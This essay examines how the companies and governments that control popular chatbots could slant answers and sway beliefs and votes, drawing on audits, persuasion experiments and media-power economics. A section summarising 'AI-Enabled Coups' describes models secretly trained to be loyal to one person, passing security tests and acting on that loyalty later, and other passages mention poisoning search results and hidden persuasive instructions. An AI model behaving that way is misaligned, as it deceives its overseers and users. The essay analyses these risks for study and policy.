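# Control of widely used AI models and influence over what people believe and decide

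## How an AI model's answers are shaped and who can change them

A few companies and some governments decide how AI models used by more than a billion people answer questions, edit text and recommend choices. That control may let them influence what people believe and how they vote or spend. People who study this disagree about how serious the danger is and whether it comes more from companies or governments. Much of the disagreement is over where in the process someone can slant an answer, who has the access to do so, and whether outsiders would notice.

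An *AI model* is the trained system that produces the answers. Training sets its *weights*, the numbers that make up the model, and whoever has the weights can run and alter the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their best models. Anyone may download the weights of an *open-weight model*. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are *chatbots*, products that combine a model with a chat window and a lot of other software. The *supplier* is the company or state body that builds and operates a model, and the *owner* is the person or group with the final say over the supplier. Other companies can build their own products on a supplier's model through its *API*, or developer interface, so people often use a model without knowing whose it is.

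The EU's AI Act uses the word "provider" both for whoever develops an AI system and for whoever puts it on the market. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) separates the two, because a "downstream provider" may sell a product whose model it bought from another company. Both companies can then shape the product's answers.

*Slant* is a consistent tilt across a model's answers toward one side of a disputed question, whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers look for it by running an *audit*, in which they put a set list of questions to a model or product and score the answers. Experimenters separately measure whether slant changes people's minds. They report a *persuasive effect*, which is the average change in agreement, in points on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with people who had an unrelated conversation.

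### From the keyboard to the answer

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a voter named Taylor who asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about her ballot in the Los Angeles primary. Claude linked to voter guides and described each race. Taylor was torn over the vote for mayor and wanted to help stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican who for a while looked likely to take one of the two places in the general election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a City Council member. Bass and Raman both advanced. Nothing in the story suggests that anyone had biased the advice, but it depended on a guess about how other people would vote, which one voter can't easily check.

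The product adds standing instructions to a question like Taylor's before the model receives it, as Sadeddine and colleagues describe. If the product has web search, it also fetches pages that match the question and adds their text. The model then writes a reply by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Broadly, someone can tilt the reply either by changing the model's weights, which alters its predictions in every conversation, or by changing the text that arrives with the question, which alters them only where that text is present. Separate software can also block or edit the finished reply.

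Marc Faddoul, writing in the Taipei Times (2026), lists five layers at which a company can shape a model's answers: training data, post-training, web search, system prompts and safety filters. Faddoul directs AI Forensics, a group that investigates algorithms, and argues for outside oversight of chatbots. The list is sound whether or not one accepts that argument, though it needs a few additions.

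The choice of training data is the first thing that shapes a model's answers. The supplier decides which text to include and how heavily to weight each source, and suppliers do not usually share full details. Elon Musk launched an online encyclopedia, Grokipedia, in October 2025 to provide training data for Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Publishers also have some influence. They can ask crawlers to stay away from their websites, and large publishers can sell access. Sadeddine and colleagues cite an estimate of $250 million over five years for OpenAI's deal with News Corp. Small newspapers and blogs cannot realistically negotiate with every supplier, so the training data may lean toward big publishers even if nobody wanted a political result. In Taylor's case, training data probably had less effect on what the model said about the state of the race, which was fresh news, than on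 the background it used to describe a Republican or an incumbent.

*Post-training* is the later stage in which a supplier teaches a model how to behave and what to refuse. Human reviewers rate sample answers, and the supplier adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to give the kinds of answers the reviewers preferred. Increasingly, another AI model does the rating, following written principles. Whoever writes the rating guidelines therefore decides whether naming a candidate counts as helpful or as overstepping. Post-training costs far less than training a large model from scratch. Anyone can post-train an open-weight model, and some suppliers let API customers adjust a copy of a closed one.

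Some suppliers publish a document that states how the model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. A supplier can rewrite this document quickly, but the model's answers won't change until its training or instructions do. A supplier could also train a model to act contrary to its published rules. Still, the document gives outsiders a standard for checking the model's answers, which no other step in shaping those answers provides.

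The fastest way to change a model's answers is to edit its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the operator gives it before the user's message. Users usually don't see this prompt, and changing it requires no retraining. Grok's prompt became public in 2025, and Faddoul quotes one of its directives: "do not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect." When Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in May 2025, xAI blamed "unauthorized modifications", an explanation that is believable only because so few people are needed to make such a change. A company that builds on the API writes its own system prompt. A campaign could therefore use a well-known model to offer a voter guide that looks neutral, with instructions to favor its candidate that users would not see.

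Web search probably did the most to shape the facts in Taylor's answer. The supplier's software picks a few pages out of very many, much as a search engine ranks results, and the model writes from those. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 151,872 answers from seven AI products about that year's American races carried 1,571,181 citations, or about ten per answer. The choice of pages often serves voters poorly. When the States United Democracy Center (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common voting questions, the answers pointed to the state's official election website less than half the time. Outsiders can also influence answers by publishing pages for the software to find. Democracy Works' *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* (2026) repeats a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology,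 a policy group, that models may be open to "algorithmic poisoning" of this general sort. Users can check the pages an answer links to, but it doesn't link to the pages the software passed over.

Memory tailors a model's answers to the user. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, reports that ChatGPT's memory draws on earlier conversations, including details the user never asked it to keep. Users can switch memory off, and this is the only point in the process where they have real control. But even with memory off, the model often receives the user's full name, approximate location and data about past use. In the project's test, memory moved answers slightly toward the user's party.

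A model may refuse to answer because post-training taught it to, or because a filter blocked the question before it reached the model or the answer before it reached the user. Suppliers have good reasons for some refusals, such as withholding instructions for making a bomb. The same methods are also used for censorship, as when filters on Chinese chatbots remove references to the Tiananmen Square massacre. Policies on political advice clearly differ in their results. ChatGPT rarely gives the kind of recommendation that Taylor got from Claude, and the Algorithms+Elections Project found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Users can see a refusal, but they can't see that a filter has rewritten a sentence or that a rule covers one party's scandals and not the other's.

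Paid placement is a newer form of influence. OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT for 2026, and Faddoul expects them to raise the same doubts about objectivity that search engines do. Payment that changes the wording of an answer would be much harder to spot than the familiar labeled advertisement beside it, and experiments have begun to test how such payment affects people's choices.

The last decision is who gets access at all. The supplier sets prices, chooses which countries to serve, and can close an account or cut off a company that depends on the API. Most suppliers run their models partly on computers rented from cloud hosts, and a host can end the contract. A host that serves an open-weight model itself can also set the system prompt and the filters. States can also shut out a service. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians'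 data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in the country for about four weeks.

A government seldom needs to alter the software itself to influence a model's answers. It can pass a law, issue an order or attach conditions to a purchase. It can also use *jawboning*, which is informal pressure on a company to change speech that the government could not lawfully order changed. This pressure can be applied in a phone call that the public may never learn about.

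In rough orders of magnitude, the nine points compare as follows.

| Point | Who can change it | Speed and cost | What a user could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Supplier; publishers, by selling or withholding text; governments, by law | Months and large sums for a new model | Almost nothing |
| Post-training | Supplier; some API customers; anyone with open weights | Days to weeks; far cheaper than a new model | Only that answers differ |
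| Published behavior document | Supplier, sometimes under government pressure | Hours to edit; no effect until training or prompts follow | The text, but not whether the model fits it |
| System prompt | Supplier; company building on the API; host of an open-weight model | Minutes; almost free | Nothing, unless someone publishes or leaks it |
| Web search | Supplier; company building on the API; outsiders who publish pages | Hours to weeks; cheap | The links, but not the pages left out |
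| Memory | User; supplier | Seconds for the user | The setting, but not its effect on an answer |
| Refusals and filters | Supplier; company building on the API; some cloud hosts; governments, by order | Minutes to days for a filter; cheap | A refusal, but not a silent edit |
| Paid placement | Supplier, with advertisers' money | Days, once a sales system exists | A labeled advertisement, but not an unlabeled preference |
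| Access | Supplier; cloud host; government | Hours to days; costs the supplier revenue | A loss of service, but not always a switch to a weaker model |

The faster ways to change a model's answers also tend to be harder to see from outside. The system prompt and the filters are the easiest to change and among the hardest to see, so an owner in a hurry or under pressure from a government would have little reason to start with the training data.

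### An answer with no public copy

Owners of newspapers and social media companies have long been able to favor one side. Faddoul argues that chatbots go further because they act as editors as well as curators, combining articles into a single answer in their own wording, whereas Facebook and Google chose which articles to show.

A chatbot's answers are also harder for other people to check than a newspaper or a social media feed. Every buyer of a newspaper gets the same edition, so a rival can quote it and a library can keep it. A social media feed is personal, but most of the items in it are posts with an author and a web address, which other people can look up. A chatbot writes its answer for one person, in a private account, when they ask. The user may save or share the answer, and the supplier usually has a record, but there is no public copy to compare it with.

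Comparing answers is also hard because ChatGPT does not give exactly the same answer twice. A voter who gets a strange reply can't tell whether it reflects a policy or chance. The Algorithms+Elections Project therefore sent each question four times from each participant's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. This let the researchers subtract the ordinary variation between two answers from the difference between answers with and without memory. The method took a lot of work to cover one product in five states. Many audits use the API instead, which is easier, but the products people use come with other instructions, search tools and memory.

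Auditors should still be able to detect a prompt that slants every user's answers, because it will slant theirs too, if they repeat their tests enough times. A slant that applies only to certain users, or only in the last week before an election, is harder to detect because auditors may never receive the slanted answers.

### How many people ask, and what they ask about

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in total in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* on September 29, 2026. Google's parent company, Alphabet, said on October 28 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to the trade site PPC Land. The two figures are not directly comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but is missing from most weekly counts.

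In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people, 49% of US adults said they use chatbots, and about a quarter said they use them every day (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Use is concentrated, with 44% of adults using ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude (Pew Research Center, 2026). While 42% of adults search for information with chatbots, only 13% get news from them. User counts are a poor measure of *attention share*, the part of a person's total information use that goes to one source. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT one question a week but watches television news every night still counts as a ChatGPT user.

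Many people also see AI answers without opening a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across such summaries at least sometimes. Pew's figure in autumn 2025 was 65%.

Estimates of the share of American adults who use AI for election information range from 8% to 40%. The low figure comes from *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), which reports another Pew survey, of 5,273 adults between October 12 and 18, 2026. The high figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. The Algorithms+Elections Project, which cites both figures, attributes the gap to how the pollsters ask the question. Pew's margin of error was plus or minus 1.5 percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain the gap.

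The wording of a survey question can greatly affect how many people appear to use chatbots for political information. Pew asked only about people's current use of chatbots for the 2026 elections, three weeks before the vote, and each of those limits lowers the count. The number is much higher when the question covers politics in general. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves up to 44% who do so at least occasionally. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) measured plans rather than current use, and reports that in May 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. That survey recruited people through online advertisements and text messages, whereas Pew draws its panel at random.

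The percentage also depends on which group is counted. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), from the news site Fingerlakes1.com, notes that Pew's 8% of all adults is 15% of chatbot users. Questions about AI can also cover more than chatbots. In Britain, one in five adults reported using a chatbot or an AI search service to look up elections in 2026, according to the newsletter Anchor Change, and that question includes people who only typed into a search box. Even a broad question can miss some exposure, because someone who reads a summary above the search results may not think of it as using AI.

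The narrow figure is probably the better guide to direct influence on votes, especially when broken down by what people were looking for. Of the 427 people in Pew's sample who were using chatbots for election information, 76% wanted candidates' positions and 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read. Forty percent, or about 3% of American adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, as Taylor did. That share could matter in a close race, but only if these people got answers that leaned the same way and acted on them.

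## The view that a few suppliers of AI endanger self-government

Only about 3% of American adults ask chatbots for help choosing a candidate, but people who call the suppliers a danger to democracy are mostly thinking about where use is heading and how few people could change the chatbots' answers.

People who hold this view work both outside and inside the AI industry. Faddoul, in the Taipei Times, worries less about AI systems going rogue than about a few self-interested companies becoming gatekeepers of information for a growing share of the population. Dario Amodei runs one of those companies, Anthropic. In a January 2026 essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he placed AI companies next after governments among those who might misuse powerful AI, and wrote that they could "use their AI products to brainwash their massive consumer user base".

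The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Many people rely on a few models for information and advice.
2. A supplier can tilt every copy of its model at once.
3. Users and outsiders have trouble seeing the tilt.
4. Elections and policies can turn on small shifts in opinion.
5. So suppliers hold power over collective decisions, and nobody granted it to them.

Evidence could show any of the first four statements to be wrong. The conclusion also depends on a moral premise, that power over public decisions should come from the public.

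### How well the premises hold up

The claim that people rely on a few models is currently the least certain of these, because user counts don't show how many users get political opinions from a chatbot.

The claim about copies is better supported. A newspaper owner who wants slanted coverage needs editors and reporters to go along, and some of them may resign or talk. A supplier can slant a model's answers by changing one set of instructions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Tucker Carlson in an interview that he loses sleep over "very small decisions" about a model's behavior that probably affect hundreds of millions of people (Fortune, 2025). The word "every" is a little too strong, though, because a slant in ChatGPT's system prompt would not reach products that other companies build through the API. A slant in the weights would reach them.

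Altman doesn't accept the conclusion. When Carlson asks in that interview whether AI will lead to a radical concentration of power, Altman answers, "It looks like not" (transcript from The Singju Post). He used to worry about this a lot, but now expects billions of people to become more capable together. That scares him much less than a few people gaining a lot more power.

Users seem bad at noticing when a model misleads them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed political issues with AI models and with human persuaders. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A slant made of true but carefully chosen facts would presumably be even harder to notice. Professional auditors have better methods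 than a participant in one conversation, so this result doesn't settle whether they would notice a slant.

Small shifts in votes can decide some elections. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. A slant in a model's answers could decide an election that close only if it moved people in the same direction and its effect lasted until they voted, despite the other side's response.

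Proponents of this view object that nobody granted AI suppliers this power, and Amodei has said much the same about his own position. Fortune (2026) quotes him as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". One reply is that nobody elected newspaper owners either. Proponents answer that there were more newspaper owners and that anyone could read what they printed.

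The argument is about what suppliers could do, so it does not depend on any of them having abused that ability. Even if a supplier never slants an answer, the public still depends on its restraint. I think this is a fair point about power in general, but it makes the danger easy to overstate, because many large companies could do harm they have no reason to do.

### Power when every campaign has the same tools

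A common worry about AI in politics is that rich campaigns will buy better persuaders than poor ones. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that even if all campaigns had equal access, the suppliers could still gain power. In their experiments, AI models were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations, although most of the effect had faded months later. If campaigns come to depend on such models, whoever decides which positions a model will argue for can give one side an advantage.

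Suppose a city is voting on rent control, and both campaigns pay the same price for the same model. The supplier has trained it in a way that makes it argue readily against rent control but hedge or decline when asked to argue in favor. The campaigns have equal access to the model, but one gets much more help making its case. The supplier has not spoken to voters or published anything false. It may not have meant to take a side, since a broad rule against "harmful" requests could happen to block one campaign's best arguments.

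Human advocates can also refuse work, but a campaign can usually hire someone else. The experiments used models from four suppliers, so a campaign that one supplier refused could try the other three. A supplier's refusal would matter much more if its model were far better than the next option, or if all the suppliers refused the same side.

The researchers, not the suppliers, told the models what to argue in these experiments, so the point about suppliers is inferred from the models' skill rather than measured. Hackenburg and colleagues also describe how the same skill could spread power out. Cheap advocacy could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals, and fact-filled conversations could leave citizens better informed. The second benefit depends on the facts being right. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.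 Since the participants couldn't tell the difference, accuracy would depend largely on the people who build and deploy the models.

They also list practical obstacles. A campaign has to reach people and then hold their attention for roughly as long as a typical conversation in the experiments, which lasted 14 minutes. These obstacles are smaller for a supplier, because its users open the chatbot themselves. But most users come for something other than politics, and they would notice if the model answered an unrelated question with a political speech.

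### Measuring power by attention

The economist Andrea Prat developed a way to measure this sort of power before chatbots were common. *Media Power* (Prat, 2018) defines a media organization's power as its ability to make voters choose differently than they would if reporting were unbiased. The measure is an upper bound on what an organization could do under bad conditions, not a forecast of what it will do.

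Applying the index to AI suppliers is a fairly natural extension of Prat's work. Prat's 2015 working version of *Media Power* counts news aggregators such as Google News as sources in their own right, because a company that can freely change which stories its software favors can distort the news as much as a newspaper can. The same is true of a company whose chatbot picks and summarizes pages.

The index uses attention share because market share can be misleading. Kennedy and Prat (2019), in *Where do people get their news?*, show this with an imaginary country with two television channels, two newspapers and two news websites. Each source reaches a third of voters and has half the market on its own platform, so all six look equally important by the usual measures. But one television channel is the only source its viewers have, while each website shares its readers with two other sources.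 If people divide their attention equally among the sources they follow, the channel has a third of all attention and each website has a ninth. Similarly, a supplier could dominate the market for chatbots and still have a small attention share if its users got most of their news from television.

Kennedy and Prat also give the simplest derivation of the formula. Suppose candidate B would win a share *s* of the vote if all reporting were fair. A source with attention share *a* now backs candidate A, and in the worst case it wins over a fraction *a* of the electorate, whatever those people would otherwise have done. B's share falls to (1 − *a*)*s*. The race is tied when (1 − *a*)*s* = 1/2, and solving for B's original lead, 2*s* − 1, gives the power of the source:

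Power = min(1, *a* / (1 − *a*))

The result is the largest lead that the source could wipe out. It is capped at 1 because no candidate can lead by more than 100 points, and a source with half of all attention reaches that cap.

A supplier with 25% of all attention might be the only source for 25 people in 100 and unused by the other 75, or it might provide a quarter of what everyone reads. The average is 25% either way, so the formula gives 0.25/0.75, or one third. At worst, the supplier could force a tie in a race that B would otherwise have won by about 67% to 33%.

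The two arrangements give different results when voters remember more. The simple formula describes voters who each remember a single news item. Suppose voters instead remember a great many items and go with the majority of them. In the first arrangement, the 75 people who never use the supplier all see accurate news and vote for the better candidate, who wins 75 to 25, so the supplier has no power. In the second, everyone gets a quarter of their reading from the supplier, so its slant affects every voter. Unless the fair evidence favors B by at least two to one, most of what each voter remembers will favor A, and A wins. For this case Prat replaces *a* in the formula with the attention share of the median voter, which is zero in the first arrangement and 25% in the second.

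| | The only source for 25 people in 100 | A quarter of everyone's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Attention share | 25% | 25% |
| Power if voters remember one item | 33 points | 33 points |
| Power if voters remember very many items | 0 | 33 points |
| Worst case for any mix of memories | 33 points | 33 points |

In *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Prat warns that a source is especially dangerous when its audience has no other source. This is true for each person in that audience, but if they make up only 25 of 100 voters, the 75 well-informed voters can outvote them. A chatbot that nearly everyone consults a little could therefore affect an election more than one that a small group relies on heavily.

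These numbers rest on pessimistic assumptions: voters take slanted news at face value and never leave the source, other sources do not respond, and the owner cares only about winning and ignores lost profits. Another assumption, that voters can't see how many items the source left out, fits chatbots quite well. The others are more doubtful.

Kennedy and Prat relax the worst of these assumptions, that all voters are naive, by supposing that only a share *v* are naive and that slant has no effect on the rest. A supplier's power is then *va* / (1 − *va*), where *a* is its share of attention. If a quarter of voters are naive, a supplier with 25% of attention can wipe out a lead of about 7 points instead of 33.

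The figures for today's chatbots are probably much smaller. If the 8% of American adults who told Pew they use chatbots for election information all used the same one and got a quarter of their election news from it, its attention share would be 2%. Its power would be about 2 points at worst, or half a point if a quarter of voters were naive. That is enough to change a very close race. This estimate leaves out the AI summaries in search results, which far more people see.

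Older media had much larger shares when Kennedy and Prat analyzed a 2017 survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries. The leading news organization in an average country had about 12% of attention. The BBC, a public broadcaster, had 34% in the United Kingdom, the highest share in the study. In 27 of the countries, a state-funded or state-sponsored broadcaster was among the top three. Some of these broadcasters are well protected from political interference and others are not, but the concern about concentrated attention applies to governments as well as companies.

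Concentrated private ownership can also make it easier for a government to control what the public hears. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Prat explains that a politician who wants to suppress a damaging story must compensate every outlet that could publish it for giving up the scoop, so silencing ten owners costs more than silencing two. Vladimiro Montesinos, the security chief of Peru's president Alberto Fujimori, kept records of such payments to most of the country's television networks and newspapers. Prat also reports that leaders stay in office about five years on average in countries where the newspaper audience is less concentrated, and more than ten where it is highly concentrated. Causation could partly run the other way, because long-serving leaders have more opportunity to help friendly owners buy up the press. Still, a government that wanted to change chatbots'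 answers would find it easier to influence three suppliers than thirty.

### Taking power without winning an argument

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a more extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers to take control of buildings and officials to carry out orders. Those people can refuse, which helps protect democracies. AI that could do their jobs would weaken this protection, and a very small group might then be able to carry out a coup even in an established democracy.

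"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" describes three ways this could happen. A head of government or a military leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI project could train models to be secretly loyal to him or her. The models would pass security tests and act on that loyalty only after the armed forces had adopted them. Or a few people in a company or government could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them for strategy, weapons development, hacking and persuasion until they were strong enough to take over.

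Influence over belief is secondary in this argument. Persuasion could help the group win allies, discredit opponents or delay a response, but a group with a loyal automated army would not need to change many minds. Experiments that found only weak persuasive effects would do little to refute the argument, which depends much more on how capable AI becomes and on whether governments and armies hand over critical work to it without good safeguards.

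A secretly loyal model is like a slanted chatbot in that someone has trained it to behave in a way that outsiders are not supposed to find. Better methods for detecting one might help detect the other.

The coup argument is a reason to fear governments as well as companies. A government already has soldiers, police and legal authority, even if a company has the best models. Amodei similarly argues that AI companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and would have to break the law, or at least act very suspiciously, to build most of the tools of an autocracy.

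### Control of computing power and data

Some critics think that ownership of the resources needed to build AI is a more basic problem than what chatbots say. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued this in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. Around 2012 it became clear that existing methods worked much better with more data and computing power. The big technology companies had the most of both, and used this advantage to hire talent and to buy or outspend competitors. They also controlled many of the ways to make money from the results.

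New companies appeared, but they needed help from established ones. AI Now points out that Microsoft backed OpenAI, that Amazon and Google backed Anthropic, and that the list of leading companies hardly changed between 2023 and 2025.

Radsch (2026), in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, connects the small number of AI suppliers to what people think. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft put AI into devices, browsers and office software that people already use, and they choose the default settings. Many people thus end up with a particular AI model without choosing it. Radsch calls the result "cognitive capture" and says the industry's concentration makes it possible.

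If this view is right, making one chatbot more balanced would not solve the main problem, because the same few companies could still set prices, choose the defaults and decide who gets computing power.

AI Now was less sure that this power would last, calling it "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption". It described the industry as a bubble, noting that OpenAI had lost $5 billion but was valued at $300 billion. It also argued that the big technology companies would gain from data center construction even if AI disappointed.

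The economic argument could be correct even if chatbots never changed anyone's vote, because control over prices and access is itself a kind of power. But the argument can't establish on its own that suppliers shape public opinion, because a company that owns data centers and controls default settings has the opportunity to influence its users but may not change their minds.

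## The view that minds are hard to change and competition restrains owners

People who doubt the danger mostly accept that a few companies control the popular models, but doubt that this control can change many votes. Some of their reasons concern how people respond to messages and others concern how companies make money, so one set could be right and the other wrong.

### Why people resist persuasion

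The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are not gullible. According to the summary by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed Mercier, people don't simply accept what a majority or a charismatic leader tells them, and preachers, politicians and advertisers find mass persuasion very hard. People weigh a message against what they already believe and how much they trust the source.

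Research on election campaigns is consistent with this view. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a review of 40 field experiments which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. Repetition can also backfire, as when hearing Donald Trump's false statements repeatedly made Republicans more likely to believe them but Democrats less likely.

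The weakness of ads is poor evidence that chatbots are weak too, because ads interrupt people, while chatbots answer questions people chose to ask. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments, with 19,145 participants, in which recent models were more persuasive than standard campaign ads. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that models have become very good at persuasion but doubts that this will easily turn into influence outside experiments.

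Trust could also change. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which only 27% of people trusted generative AI for political news, but they expect trust to rise as models become more accurate. Someone who has gotten good answers about recipes and tax forms for years has some reason to believe the same chatbot about a ballot measure, so the habits that protect people from strangers may not protect them from a chatbot they trust.

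Skeptics first made their case about the threat of outsiders using AI to flood the internet with falsehoods. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that this would matter little, because false stories are already plentiful and most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets. This argument is good against worries about fake articles but weaker against worries about AI suppliers, because a popular chatbot may become one of those mainstream sources.

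### How much politics reaches users

A persuasive model can't persuade people who never discuss politics with it. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, examined 4.3 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them, using a definition broad enough to include help with government forms. Users asked for information or an explanation in about 65% of the political messages, and gave an opinion or argued in only 9%. The collections are not a representative sample, and the political share ranged from 3.3% in one to 18.7% in another, which held conversations that users had chosen to share.

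Data from Claude suggest a lower figure. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the newsletter Free Systems, reports that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations in April and May 2026. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The political share rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May, so data from a month without elections understate use near an election.

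Even if a small share of chatbot conversations are about politics, they can involve a large share of users. If someone has 500 conversations with a chatbot in a year and asks about an election in one of them, only 0.2% of their conversations are political, but that one answer could affect how they vote.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a supplier might influence people's political views through their everyday use of a chatbot. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified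 chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.49 points. When the researchers treated one question as a ballot proposal, the shifts were 1 percentage point for hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

The hidden instructions led the chatbot to mention basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never saw a mention. That share would have been higher, but after five weeks, when only a third of the group had seen one, the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics to discuss.

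The hidden arguments' limited reach explains only part of their small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the arguments moved the people who received them by 0.09 points, roughly twice the average for the whole group but only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded. Sustained conversations about politics seem to be scarce, and passing mentions are a poor substitute for them.

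Exposure also varies by topic, much more than persuasiveness does. On the researchers' platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and economic problems in 1.8%, a 45-fold difference. AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten issues that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Data on what people discuss with a chatbot would therefore be more useful for predicting its political influence than another measurement of its persuasiveness.

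The field experiment is the best evidence the skeptics have, but it doesn't rule out an effect large enough to decide a close election. The ballot estimate is consistent with anything from a 1.6-point shift in the wrong direction to a 3.7-point shift in the intended one. The researchers also changed only the model's system prompt and told it to be restrained, whereas a determined supplier could train a model to persuade. On the other hand, they paid people to use the chatbot and chose an issue on which they expected views to be easy to change.

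Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that every campaign and intelligence agency can already use these models, yet there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies. This should lower estimates of the danger somewhat, but it is stronger evidence about campaigns, which have to find an audience, than about the models' suppliers.

### When rival messages cancel out

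Chatbots can persuade individual voters and still leave an election unchanged if both parties have equally good ones and reach the same number of people. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that in experiments in four countries, chatbots could move voters toward either side, often shifting opponents' preferences by 10 points or more.

Competition helps more against campaigns than against chatbot suppliers, because a campaign can answer its opponent's ads but can't reply to what a chatbot says in a private conversation. Suppose 40% of voters use one chatbot, which moves its users 2 points to the left, and another 10% use a second, which moves them 2 points to the right. The electorate still moves 0.6 points to the left, because the first chatbot has four times as many users. If both slant the same way, the electorate moves a full point.

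### What a slanted supplier stands to lose

A supplier that slants its answers could also lose customers. Simon and Altay argue that it would be a "death sentence" for most news sources if competitors exposed them for using AI to mislead. Economists have studied this kind of discipline in the news business, and two well-known models give conflicting results about the effect of competition.

In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro assume that readers want the truth but can't tell which sources are good. Readers therefore trust a source more when its reports fit what they already expect. This gives even a source with no political aims a reason to report what readers expect.

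For example, suppose readers think there is a 70% chance that a new tax will raise money and a 30% chance that it will fail. Good sources are always right, ordinary ones are right 80% of the time, and readers consider a given source equally likely to be either. If they assume that the source reports honestly, hearing that the tax will raise money increases their confidence that the source is good from 50% to 53%, while hearing that it will fail lowers their confidence to 44%. An ordinary source whose evidence points to failure therefore has a reason to hide that evidence.

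The incentive changes if readers may learn the truth. Their confidence that a source is good rises to 56% if it is proved right and falls to zero if it is proved wrong, since good sources never err. With these numbers, an ordinary source does better by reporting honestly if readers have more than about a 38% chance of learning the truth. Competition raises that chance because a rival may publish the truth.

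Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer start from a different assumption in *The Market for News* (2005), which is that readers like news that agrees with them. Let the facts be *d* on some scale, the readers' belief *b*, and the slant that a newspaper adds *s*, so that it prints *d* + *s*. Readers dislike inaccuracy, at a cost of *cs*², and they dislike being contradicted, at a cost of *k*(*d* + *s* − *b*)². The slant that minimizes the total is

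*s* = (*k* / (*c* + *k*)) × (*b* − *d*)

If readers dislike inaccuracy and having their beliefs contradicted equally, the newspaper prints a story halfway between the facts and their shared belief. A competitor would do the same, so competition lowers the price but doesn't reduce the slant. If readers disagree with each other, competing newspapers slant their stories toward different camps, and only someone who reads both can get a fairly accurate picture.

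The models apply to different kinds of questions. People will soon notice if a chatbot gets the date of an election wrong, but events may never show whether a tax is fair. Rivals are also less likely to notice a mistake when answers are private. A newspaper has to choose one slant for all its readers, while a chatbot with memory can agree with each user separately. Having many suppliers might not prevent that, and having only one wouldn't either.

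In both models, owners want profit and so have no reason to push their own politics on unwilling customers. But an owner who cares more about politics than money may accept the lost profit, and a rich one can afford it for a long time.

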